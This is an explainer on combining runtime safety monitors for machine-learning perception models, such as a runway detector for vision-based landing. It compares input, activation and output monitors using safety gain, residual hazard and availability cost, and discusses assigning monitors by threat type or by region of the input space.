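# Combining Several Safety Monitors for One Perception Model

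## What a safety monitor does and why one is seldom enough

A safety monitor checks a machine-learning model while the model is in use and raises an alarm when the rest of the system should not rely on the model's output. Engineers pair such monitors with perception models, which turn raw sensor data into estimates such as the position of a pedestrian, the distance to the next car, or the location of a runway in a camera image. A perception model can fail without outward signs, and no known monitor catches every kind of failure. Engineers therefore tend to use several monitors, and must then decide which failures each one should cover and how to combine their alarms into one decision.

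A runway detector for landing aircraft shows how the parts work. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network that takes one camera image from an approach and returns a rectangle around the runway, with a confidence score. A vision-based landing system computes the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image, so a misplaced rectangle leads to a wrong position. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) work on a similar system that locates the corners of the runway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, they warn that on a typical approach an error of more than two pixels may put the computed position off by hundreds of metres.

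A safety monitor runs alongside the detector and accepts or rejects each image or each detection. A rejection raises an alarm that triggers a recovery action, such as switching to a backup sensor, returning control to the pilot or abandoning the landing.

Safety monitors are older than machine learning, and they are easy to specify for simple sensors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can turn that rule into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses. Nobody can write a comparable rule for pixels, which is why engineers train a network instead. An object detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class or draw a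 box of the wrong size. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists these errors and points out that a monitor can't observe any of them directly, because the true state of the scene is unavailable for comparison during operation. Every monitor of a perception model therefore works from indirect signs, and a sign that accompanies one kind of error may be absent from another.

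### Four places to look for signs of error

Ferreira and colleagues classify monitors outside the model by whether they collect evidence from the model's input, its internal activations, its output or other sensors. Aviation guidance uses much the same division. According to Valentin and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency names the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation as targets for monitoring.

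An input monitor examines the image before the detector processes it. The runway study's monitor computes four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and raises an alarm if any of them falls in the extreme tails of its distribution in the training images. Heavy fog or a defective camera shifts these values, but an unfamiliar object on the runway may hardly change them. Ferreira and colleagues judge that this kind of signal processing falls short on new classes of object. The input monitor also uses no information about the detector, so it may miss cases where the detector fails on an ordinary image.

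Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute on the way to an answer. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer before the output, kept only those from correct detections, and drew boxes around them. The monitor raises an alarm when new values fall outside the boxes. Activations provide evidence about the model itself, but that evidence can be weak. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) used them to predict when a road-vehicle detector that works from laser scans has missed an object. Its best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704, meaning it ranked a frame with a miss above a frame without one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without one. Designers must also choose which layers to monitor, and the survey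 finds no settled guidance on how to do so.

The easiest evidence to obtain is the model's output. A monitor can reject detections with a low confidence score, or compare successive video frames and raise an alarm when an object repeatedly disappears and reappears. But confidence is a poor guide on unfamiliar inputs. Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95. Missed objects are even harder to catch, because they may leave no detection to score. In experiments by Yatbaz and colleagues, a monitor based on confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. They suspect this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and therefore have a higher top score.

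Other sensors give an independent view of the scene. The survey describes a monitor that compares an object detector's results on images from two cameras. An object that appears in only one result suggests that the detector missed it in the other. A monitor can also check the geometry of a predicted scene against laser scans. Such checks work well for geometric tasks, such as runway detection, but are of little use when the task is only to decide what category something belongs to. They also require an extra sensor, which Yatbaz and colleagues note is not always worth its cost if used only for monitoring.

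### Outside the domain, outside the data, or simply wrong

Engineers speak loosely of inputs that a model "cannot handle", and the phrase covers three different conditions.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the documented set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. The runway detector's ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain, a runway with distinctive markings that is fully visible in the image, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone is a set of ranges for position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle within 10 degrees either way. A monitor can check whether the aircraft is inside the cone using satellite navigation and inertial sensors, without analysing the image.

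An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the model's training data. What counts as OOD therefore depends on the training set, which may not match the specification. Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 runway training images with the approach cone and found that only 7,868 lay inside it. They discarded the others. If they had kept them, images from outside the ODD would have counted as normal training data.

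An input is out-of-model-scope (OMS) when this particular model gives a wrong output for it. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for an input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, the scope of the model is

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and everything else is out of scope. Train a second network on the same images and it will probably have a different scope. The scope also depends on how much error the engineers tolerate. Dario and colleagues count a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and the true rectangle makes up at least 70% of the area that the two cover together, and a single missed or spurious runway makes the whole image count as an error.

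*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses two images from a standard set of small photographs to show that looking unusual is different from being misclassified. One is a cat, brightened so strongly that the network's accuracy on images treated this way drops from 93.7% to 37.9%, but the network still classifies it as a cat. The other is an unaltered frog from the same source as the training images, which the network misclassifies. A monitor that rejects unusual-looking images would reject the cat even though the network classified it correctly, and would miss the error on the frog.

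Researchers do not use these terms quite consistently. Dario and colleagues call any monitor that uses activations or outputs an "OMS monitor", regardless of what it detects. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" for an input in which the model has not found enough of the features relevant to the task, such as runway edges. They stress that this can happen well inside the ODD, and even when several models running in parallel agree. Missing features are a sign of error, but the model may still produce a right answer without them.

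### Should a monitor detect unusual inputs or actual errors?

Many studies score a monitor by how well it separates inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test. Their first objection is that nobody can say where the boundary lies. The same network is still right on 80.4% of the photographs after a milder brightening, and people could disagree about whether those photographs are out-of-distribution. Even with an agreed boundary, a perfect detector of unusual images would reject the cat, which makes the system less available, and accept the frog, which makes it less safe. Errors are unambiguous on labelled test images, since one can compare the model's answers with the labels.

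They supported the argument with experiments on 27 sets of unusual inputs (new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks), two network designs and six monitors. They conclude that excellent scores at spotting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores does not identify the one that is best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and adds that the training set itself often contains images that the model gets wrong, so the model may be wrong even on an input that resembles its training data.

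One argument for precaution is that true labels are often unavailable at run time, so engineers use shifts in the data as a stand-in for a loss of performance, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) observe in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works. Dario and colleagues consider it tolerable that an input monitor will sometimes reject images the detector handles well, because badly degraded images are rare in practice. They also have reason to distrust a monitor that depends on the network's activations, since whatever disturbs the network disturbs the monitor too. Under the heaviest image noise in their tests, such a monitor missed most of the detector's failures, while the input monitor caught them all. Guérin and colleagues themselves grant that the model cannot give a correct answer for a class of object it was never built to recognise, so rejecting such an object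 loses no correct answer.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Guérin and colleagues distinguish two ways of evaluating a monitor, but say that both camps build their monitors by the same methods. An engineer can design a monitor for fog and then score it by the errors it stops in fog. Ferreira and colleagues favor roughly this approach, judging monitors by errors but testing them against every threat type, meaning every class of inputs that can make the model fail, that the safety analysis has identified. The remaining disagreement is about test data. An error count covers only conditions that someone has thought to collect and label, so an alarm triggered by unfamiliarity alone is still useful in other conditions.

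### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To score monitors by errors one needs to record the good they do as well as the harm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for the purpose. In the simplified form that the runway study uses, each is a count over $n$ test images, where $y_i$ is the correct answer for image $x_i$ and the monitor $m$ returns 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise:

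$$\text{Safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\; m(x_i) = 1\}$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\; m(x_i) = 0\}$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i,\; m(x_i) = 1\}$$

Suppose a detector processes ten images and gets four wrong. Its monitor rejects three of those four, along with two images the detector got right.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
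|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 4 images | 2 images: availability cost 0.2 |
| Detector wrong | 1 image: residual hazard 0.1 | 3 images: safety gain 0.3 |

All three figures are shares of all inputs. The monitor caught three quarters of the errors, but its safety gain is 0.3 and could not have exceeded 0.4, because safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. Dario and colleagues describe safety gain as the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor correctly filters, which sounds like a share of the errors, but their formula divides by the number of all images. In their main test, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images, and the monitor for the approach cone, used alone, had a safety gain of 0.046, which means it caught about 23% of the errors.

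A higher safety gain does not mean a safer system. If a detector gets one image in ten wrong and its monitor catches every error, the safety gain is only 0.1, but the residual hazard is zero.

The counts are a special case of the more general measures defined by Guerin and colleagues, who assign every prediction a safety return for how safe the system will be afterwards and a mission return for its progress with its task. Safety gain is the average safety return with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is the gap in safety return that remains between the monitored model and a perfect one, and availability cost is the mission return lost by using the monitor. If the safety return is 0 for a wrong output that the monitor accepts and 1 in every other case, adding the monitor raises it by 1 exactly when the output is wrong and the monitor rejects it, which gives the formula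 above.

That choice of numbers treats every error as equally dangerous and every false alarm as harmless to safety, but either assumption may be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking, a common recovery action for cars, may itself be unsafe on a highway. In the general form, the safety gain can be negative when alarms cause more danger than they remove, but the simple count can't reflect this because it never falls below zero. The dispute over precaution also affects the third measure, availability cost. The approach-cone monitor's availability cost was 0.159, all of it from images that the specification required it to reject but that the detector happened to get right.

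### The open challenge

Designers already combine monitors. The survey cites an aircraft-taxiing system with four monitors and a drone that uses three to choose an emergency landing site. In the runway study, three monitors together stopped about half of the detector's errors, more than any one of them did alone. Each of these combinations is a solution for one system. Ferreira and colleagues report that finding the best combination in general remains difficult, and they list combining monitors as a separate open challenge at the end of their survey.

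Designers have to divide responsibility among the detection mechanisms, so that each covers certain regions of the input space or certain types of threat. They also have to combine different kinds of mechanisms, including some that do not rely purely on data, such as a plausibility check on the size or position of a detected object. Finally, they have to verify that the monitors' outputs are consistent.

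The survey does not define consistency, but requiring monitors to agree would be too strict. An input monitor may correctly accept a clear image while an activation monitor correctly rejects the detector's interpretation of it. Such a disagreement becomes a problem when it triggers two incompatible recovery actions, leaves the system with no decision, or lets one monitor's acceptance cancel an alarm that the specification requires the system to obey.

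## Assigning monitors to threat types

The simplest way to divide responsibility among monitors is by cause of failure. Engineers list what can make the perception model fail and assign one monitor to each item. They can then use the list to decide what to test and to find threats that no working monitor covers.

### From hazards to a table of threats

To draw up the list of threats, safety engineers start with a requirement on the whole system and ask how each machine-learning component could contribute to breaking it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this procedure for autonomous systems in general. How a component could contribute depends on the kind of error it makes. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025)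 built a detector that looks for people on an air taxi's landing pad. They treat a missed person as immediately unsafe, because the aircraft would land on an occupied pad. If the detector reports a person who isn't there, the aircraft can't land, which is safe for as long as it can hover, divert or hand over to a pilot.

Engineers then ask which inputs could produce those errors. Ferreira and colleagues sort these inputs into a few threat types in their survey. The simplest is an error on ordinary data, where the model is wrong even though the input resembles its training images. Another is a novel object, which belongs to none of the classes the model can report, such as a dog crossing in front of a car whose model has no class for dogs.

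In a covariate shift, the appearance of the data changes but its meaning does not. If $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, then

$$p_{\text{run}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{run}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

where the subscripts refer to operation and training. Hodge and colleagues trace such shifts to faults in the equipment (a camera that blurs, a mounting that has worked loose and vibrates), to surroundings harsher than the designers anticipated, and to training data that under-represents situations too dangerous or expensive to record.

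A semantic shift changes the content of the scene while the classes stay the same. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes, and of an overturned truck. Finally, someone may attack the model, for instance by painting black lines on a road so that the model mistakes them for a lane. For a runway detector, which has only one class, a novel object might be a straight road that it mistakes for a runway, and a semantic shift might be a runway crowded with construction vehicles.

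With the threats in hand, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the specific conditions that the hazard analysis turns up under each threat type.
2. Draw a table with a row for each condition and a column for each candidate monitor.
3. Run every monitor on test data for every row, and record safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.
4. Name as owner of each row the monitor that leaves the least residual hazard at an availability cost the operator can accept.
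5. Mark the rows in which no monitor is good enough.

If a row is marked, the engineers should add a sensor, retrain the model or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) before they claim that the system is safe.

The survey gives some guidance on which monitors to try first. Simple image statistics suit fog and camera defects. For semantic shifts, Ferreira and colleagues see more promise in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction marks the image as unusual. Methods based on the model's confidence have shown promise against novel objects, covariate shifts and attacks, but seem to do less well at finding actual errors. Against attacks, a monitor can also alter the image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes, but this requires running the model several times per image. Published results conflict, so these expectations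 can justify including a column in the table but can't replace the test.

Each threat type needs its own test data. For ordinary errors, the usual held-out test images are enough. To test for novel objects, researchers either mix in a second data set with different classes or leave some classes out of training and include them in the test. For covariate shift, they add artificial fog, noise or blur to ordinary images, or they simulate bad weather. For attacks, they run an attack algorithm on the test images. Semantic shift is harder to test because image filters can't create scenes such as an overturned truck, so someone has to photograph or simulate them.

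### Three monitors in series

Dario and colleagues propose a coarser table with only three rows, and a kind of monitor for each. They start from the observation that whatever disturbs a perception model, whether a poor specification, a gap in the training or a failing sensor, mostly reaches it through its input data. Write $X$ for all possible images, $O$ for those that comply with the ODD, $I$ for those that resemble the training data, and $D_f$ for those on which the model is right. The three classes of threat are then

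$$X \setminus O \;\text{(ODD violations)}, \qquad O \setminus I \;\text{(OOD threats)}, \qquad I \setminus D_f \;\text{(in-distribution errors)}$$

where the backslash means "but not in". If $I$ lies entirely inside $O$, the three classes do not overlap, and every error the model can make falls into exactly one of them.

Hodge and colleagues draw a similar distinction with traffic signs. For a car built for European roads, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may hardly appear in the training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because its developers tuned it for the best overall score.

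An ODD monitor covers the first class. It compares measurements such as position and speed with fixed rules, often using sensors other than the camera. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify the monitor and seek certification for it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor covers the second class by comparing the input with the training data. Dario and colleagues restrict it to the input because an alarm from a monitor that reads activations could mean either that the image is strange or that the model has misread a normal one. They leave activations and outputs to the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, which covers the third class.

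The survey's threat types fit into this scheme with some adjustment. Covariate shifts, semantic shifts and novel objects become OOD threats. Deliberate attacks count as in-distribution errors because the altered image looks normal, so the OMS monitor handles them. Fog can belong to either of the first two classes, depending on whether the specification permits flying in it.

The monitors run in series, with the ODD monitor first, then the OOD monitor, and the OMS monitor last, after the detector. The first two do not need the detector's output, so they can reject an image before the detector runs. The ODD check comes before the OOD check because the scheme assumes that the training distribution lies within the ODD. Dario and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and they had to delete more than a third of their training images to make it hold.

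They also argue that clear anomalies should be caught first because heavy disturbance makes the OMS monitor unreliable. That supports having an input monitor more than it supports putting it first. If the monitors only accept or reject, their order doesn't change which images pass, since all three must accept an image. The order does affect the computing load and which monitor raises the alarm, which may in turn affect which recovery action follows.

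### The runway study

Dario and colleagues published the scheme at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition in August 2026, along with a trial on the runway detector. They used only synthetic images, generated with Google Earth Studio, from LARD, a public collection for runway detection. They split the 7,868 training images inside the approach cone by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. A random split would have put nearly identical views of the same runway in both sets. For the detector, they adapted a pretrained YOLOv5-n, a network small enough to run in real time, to runways. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 further runways, with exactly one runway in each image. Of the rectangles the detector reported, 86.9% were correct, and it found 78.1% of the runways.

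The ODD monitor checks six numbers against the approach cone: the distance to the runway, the roll angle, the vertical path angle (2.2 to 3.8 degrees downwards), the lateral path angle (within 4 degrees either way), the pitch (8 degrees nose-down to level) and the yaw (within 10 degrees). It checks none of the ODD's other conditions, and the data set records no weather or lighting for its images.

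For the OOD monitor, Dario and colleagues borrowed four image properties from Torens and colleagues, who had asked experts on machine perception which ones matter. Brightness is the average grey value of the image and saturation the average strength of its colours. The amount of edges is the share of pixels at which a standard edge filter responds above a fixed level. Entropy measures how widely the grey values spread, and serves as a substitute for contrast:

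$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$. The team scaled each property to run from 0 to 1, fitted a curve to its values in the training images, and cut off the extremes at a quantile such as 1%. The activation check serves as the OMS monitor.

### Checking the conditions of flight

Torens and colleagues provide some evidence on ODD monitoring from twelve real flights of a drone carrying their person detector. They used the available training data and their engineering judgement to set the ODD at heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. A virtual fence kept the drone over an airfield, where the background is uniform. On several flights they deliberately broke the limits by flying at 10 or 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees,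 with mannequins standing in for people.

They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. In this labelled set, 74% of the detector's reports were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. For the labelled images inside the ODD, the figures rose to 96% and 87%. Checking whether an image was inside the ODD only required comparing flight data with fixed limits, without analysing the image itself.

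The size of the improvement is partly due to the test plan, in which the drone spent far more time outside its ODD than a working aircraft would. The figures also don't account for lost availability. Some detections outside the ODD were surely correct, and an ODD monitor would have discarded those too.

### Five corruptions at three severities

To test the other two monitors, Dario and colleagues applied five artificial corruptions, at three severities each, to the 2,212 test images. The corruptions were brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise (random grain). They did not test the ODD monitor because the corruptions left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged. All figures in the table are shares of all images.

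| Corruption | Severity | Detector wrong | OOD monitor: safety gain | OOD monitor: availability cost | OMS monitor: safety gain | OMS monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | mild | 0.281 | 0.238 | 0.572 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| | medium | 0.451 | 0.446 | 0.537 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| | severe | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | mild | 0.246 | 0.073 | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
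| | medium | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| | severe | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Fog | mild | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| | medium | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| | severe | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur | mild | 0.272 | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.092 |
| | medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| | severe | 0.407 | 0.284 | 0.433 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
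| Gaussian noise | mild | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| | medium | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.037 | 0.146 |
| | severe | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The two monitors differ most clearly under severe noise. The detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the OOD monitor stopped all of those errors. The OMS monitor stopped about 6% of them, or 4.7% of all images. This is probably because the OMS monitor examines the activations behind each rectangle the detector reports, so it has nothing to examine when the detector finds no runway in the noise. The study doesn't report how many of the errors were missed runways, but the other figures fit this explanation. The OMS monitor rejected nearly half of the images on which the detector was right and had therefore reported a rectangle.

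If that is what happened, a simple output check would help. One runway should always be visible inside the approach cone, so the system could raise an alarm whenever the detector reports none. Dario and colleagues did not test such a rule.

The OOD monitor's safety gain and availability cost under severe noise add up to 1, which means it got its perfect score by rejecting every image, whether the detector was right or wrong. It also rejected every image under medium noise, medium and severe defocus, and severe brightness. Rejecting everything is sensible when the detector fails four times out of five. But under mild noise the detector was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected practically all of those.

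To see whether a monitor's alarms carry information about errors, one can compare how often it rejects wrong and right images:

$$\text{share of errors caught} = \frac{\text{safety gain}}{e}, \qquad \text{share of correct images rejected} = \frac{\text{availability cost}}{1-e}$$

where $e$ is the detector's error rate. A monitor that rejected images by drawing lots would score the same on both. In severe fog, the OOD monitor caught 96% of the errors and rejected 94% of the correct images. It detected the fog very well, but hardly distinguished the images on which fog had misled the detector from the rest.

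Both monitors failed on medium frosted blur. The detector was wrong on 38.6% of the images. The OOD monitor stopped errors on 6.0% of the images and the OMS monitor on 6.2%, so each stopped roughly one error in six. Both also rejected images the detector got right slightly more often than images it got wrong, so rejecting images at random would have done no worse.

Torens and colleagues tested a blur that was easier to detect, made by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens on their last flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much as before, but the amount of edges never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. A defect can thus show up in just one of the four properties, and the OOD monitor misses any defect that shows up in none. Frosted blur may show up in none, though Dario and colleagues do not report which property triggered each alarm.

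Under the mild brightness change, the OOD monitor caught 85% of the errors but may still be unacceptable. Its availability cost was 0.572, meaning that it rejected more than half of all images even though the detector had handled them correctly. The OMS monitor had an availability cost of only 0.085, but it caught 23% of the errors. Which monitor to assign to this threat depends on how common the condition is. If one image in twenty were this bright, the OOD monitor's needless alarms would affect about 3% of all images. It is easier to justify such alarms on the grounds of rarity for a damaged sensor than for a slight change in light.

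These results are enough to fill in a threat table for the runway detector. Suppose a monitor can be assigned to a threat only if it stops at least 90% of the errors under that threat, however much it reduces availability.

| Threat | Owner under the scheme | Errors stopped (mild, medium, severe) | Meets the 90% requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft outside the approach cone | ODD monitor | all, by rule | yes |
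| Gaussian noise | OOD monitor | 100%, 100%, 100% | yes |
| Brightness | OOD monitor | 85%, 99%, 100% | from medium severity |
| Defocus blur | OOD monitor | 30%, 100%, 100% | from medium severity |
| Fog | ODD monitor, which has no weather data | 37%, 76%, 96% by the OOD monitor | only when severe |
| Frosted blur | OOD monitor | 19%, 16%, 70% | no |
| Unusual runways or surroundings | OOD monitor | no test | unknown |
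| Deliberate attack | OMS monitor | no test | unknown |
| Errors on uncorrupted images | OMS monitor | about 20% | no |

Several of the gaps involve mild forms of a threat, which cause a lower detector error rate but are less visible in the image. A monitor may also be unable to detect a threat assigned to it. For example, fog is assigned to the ODD monitor because the specification excludes it, but that monitor receives no weather information. The OOD monitor detects fog only when it is thick. Giving the ODD monitor a visibility report from the airport might close the gap.

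### Does any monitor win against every threat?

Assigning monitors to threat types would be unnecessary if one monitor beat the others on every type. In an early study, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) looked for such a monitor. They compared one monitor of each of three kinds: one that tries to reconstruct the input image, one that draws boxes around normal activations, and one that adjusts the model's confidence and applies a threshold. The models were small networks that classified traffic signs or everyday objects. The team built 79 test sets from three image collections, covering new classes, attacks, shifts, noise and severe sensor failures.

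Each monitor's score is a correlation coefficient that is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one no better than guessing, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The confidence monitor ranked first on more test sets than either of the other two, but the differences in rank were not statistically significant. Most scores were close to zero. On ordinary images, the monitors made results worse. The traffic-sign classifier scored 0.96 on the same scale without a monitor and between 0.50 and 0.64 with one, because false alarms cancelled so many correct answers.

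The individual results matter more for a threat table than the overall ranking. The reconstruction monitor scored best of the three on traffic signs in heavy snow (0.81) but worst on the same signs in heavy fog (−0.28). On everyday objects in heavy fog, it was the best again (0.47). Snow and fog are both covariate shifts, so a single row for covariate shift would have hidden the difference between them, and the fog result for traffic signs did not carry over to everyday objects. The table therefore needs rows for specific conditions, filled in with results from the engineers' tests on their own model.

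The benchmark is five years old, and its networks, with about 100,000 parameters, were tiny even then. The team also tuned the monitors without examples of the threats, which is realistic but, as they note, lowers the scores. Their main figures measure how well a monitor spots unusual images, not how well it catches errors. Even so, later work supports the finding that no single detector does well everywhere. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) found in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that existing tests did well in specific settings but not uniformly across different kinds of unusual input. In the 2026 runway study, the OOD monitor was far ahead on noise but no better than the OMS monitor on medium frosted blur.

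There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a universal monitor exists. Magesh and colleagues cite an earlier argument that for any single score, one can construct a kind of input on which it performs badly. They point out that ordinary data alone is enough to guarantee a limit on false alarms, but guaranteeing a detection rate requires some prior information about the unusual inputs to expect. A threat list supplies that information. Good results in the table are therefore weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect a threat that isn't in it.

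### Threats overlap, and nobody labels them in flight

The table treats threats one at a time, but an aircraft may meet several together. For example, a camera with a noisy sensor can photograph a foggy runway from outside the approach cone. Dario and colleagues applied one corruption at a time. Testing them in pairs would take much more work, since five corruptions at three severities make 90 pairs. The monitors assigned to two threats may also fail on the combination. Blur removes edges from an image and noise adds them, so an image with both could fall within the normal limits even though either defect alone would have set off the alarm.

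A deeper difficulty is that the system has no direct way to determine which row of the table applies. In a test, engineers know that an image contains fog because they put it there. In flight, the system has only the image, some other sensor readings and any alarms the monitors raise. To use only the monitor assigned to the current threat, it would first need a component to identify that threat. That component would itself be a perception model, with its own errors.

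Assignment therefore determines which monitor engineers must test against each threat, but not which monitor's alarms the system should act on. In the runway study, the OOD monitor raised alarms in fog. A rule that counted only the assigned monitor's alarms would have ignored them and relied on an ODD monitor that could not sense the weather.

All monitors stay active whichever threat appears, so each monitor's false alarms count for every threat type, including those it isn't assigned to. The scheme assigns none of the five corruptions to the OMS monitor, but that monitor still rejected between 7.6% and 15.4% of the corrupted images without cause. The third step of the procedure therefore calls for testing every monitor on every threat type, not just the pairings expected to do well.

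Knowing the threat would still be useful after an alarm, because the right recovery action depends on it. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor or noise removal can help with a covariate shift but not with a semantic one, and that the system shouldn't count on getting a better answer from the model after it meets a novel object. The pilot can tell fairly precisely what is wrong from an approach-cone alarm. An alarm from the OOD monitor could mean fog or a defective camera, and switching to a second camera would help only if the first was defective. Unless the system has further evidence, its response must be safe under every threat that could have caused the alarm.

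## Assigning monitors to regions of the input space

Engineers can also assign monitors by where an input lies instead of by what might go wrong with it. They split the possible inputs, or the conditions they arise in, into regions and give each region its own monitor or alarm threshold. For example, a runway detector might need a stricter threshold at dusk than at noon. Nobody labels threats in flight, but the system can determine its current region if the regions are defined by information it already has, such as the time, the aircraft's position or the detector's latest output.

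Let $z$ be the information that decides the region, $r(z)$ the number of the region, and $m_k$ the monitor for region $k$. The system's decision on an image $x$ is then

$$m(x, z) = m_{r(z)}(x)$$

This arrangement can fail in two ways. The region's monitor may give the wrong result for the image, or $r$ may assign the image to the wrong region, whose monitor was not designed or tested for it.

Ferreira and colleagues expected local monitors to be more effective than a general one and to make better use of limited resources, but in their survey they described the idea as unexplored for machine learning. How well it works depends largely on the choice of $z$. Engineers can base $z$ on measured operating conditions, the model's predicted class, its internal activations, or how dangerous an error would be in the system's current state.

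### Measured operating conditions

Regions are easiest to understand when their borders are values people can read off an instrument. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2023), He and Schumann worked on a network that keeps an unmanned aircraft on the runway centreline while it taxis. The network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading error in degrees. Their system chooses between whole networks rather than monitors, but the selection problem is the same.

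In their example, three networks each do well under different combinations of time of day, which governs the light, and image fuzziness. A separate program tracks both values and switches networks when the conditions change. To find out where each network does well, the team ran simulated taxi runs of about three minutes each, using a statistical model to pick the conditions expected to be most informative for each new run. Two real networks differed in a similar way when there was dirt on the lens. One performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. The other was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches to it when it detects dirt in one of those parts.

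Measured conditions can put an image in the wrong region. A clock is seldom wrong, but noon under heavy cloud may be darker than a clear evening. Fuzziness is measured with the same camera that takes the image, and a bare stretch of concrete may look fuzzy on a clear day. A condition that nobody measures can't define a region, which is the problem with fog in the runway study.

### Learning the regions from data

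Engineers can use an algorithm to draw the borders between regions. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used one to find regions of operating conditions in which a car's object detector does well or badly. They took 6,127 training images and 2,626 validation images from the BDD100K collection of road images. They described each image with eight values: labels for weather, scene type and time of day; yes-or-no marks for blur and low contrast; and numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. They also recorded whether the detector had missed an object in each image.

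The algorithm builds what Salvi and colleagues call dataclouds, which are groups of similar conditions around a typical example, or prototype. An image with conditions $o$ belongs to the cloud with prototype $p_k$ to the degree

$$\mu_k(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p_k \rVert^2 / \sigma_k^2}$$

where $\sigma_k$ reflects how widely the cloud spreads. The degree is 1 at the prototype and falls with distance, which is why the method is called fuzzy. Each cloud has a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something.

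Training produced ten clouds, eight of which predicted reliable detection. The prototype of one unreliable cloud was, unsurprisingly, a very dark image of a city street on a clear night. The other's prototype showed an overcast city street in the daytime, and few engineers would have marked that region by hand. Salvi and colleagues specified an operational design domain that excludes both clouds, and 87% of the validation images fell within it.

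They then used the learned rules as a monitor inside that domain. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.0175, a residual hazard of 0.3968 and an availability cost of 0.0145. These figures mean that the detector missed an object on about 41% of the images, and that the monitor caught roughly one in 24 of those errors. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the specification, which had already removed the conditions in which the detector is unreliable. That explanation is hard to accept for missed objects in general, because a residual hazard of 0.4 means there were still many errors to catch. An ordinary decision tree, which also splits the conditions into regions, had a safety gain of 0.193, but its availability cost was also far higher, at 0.206.

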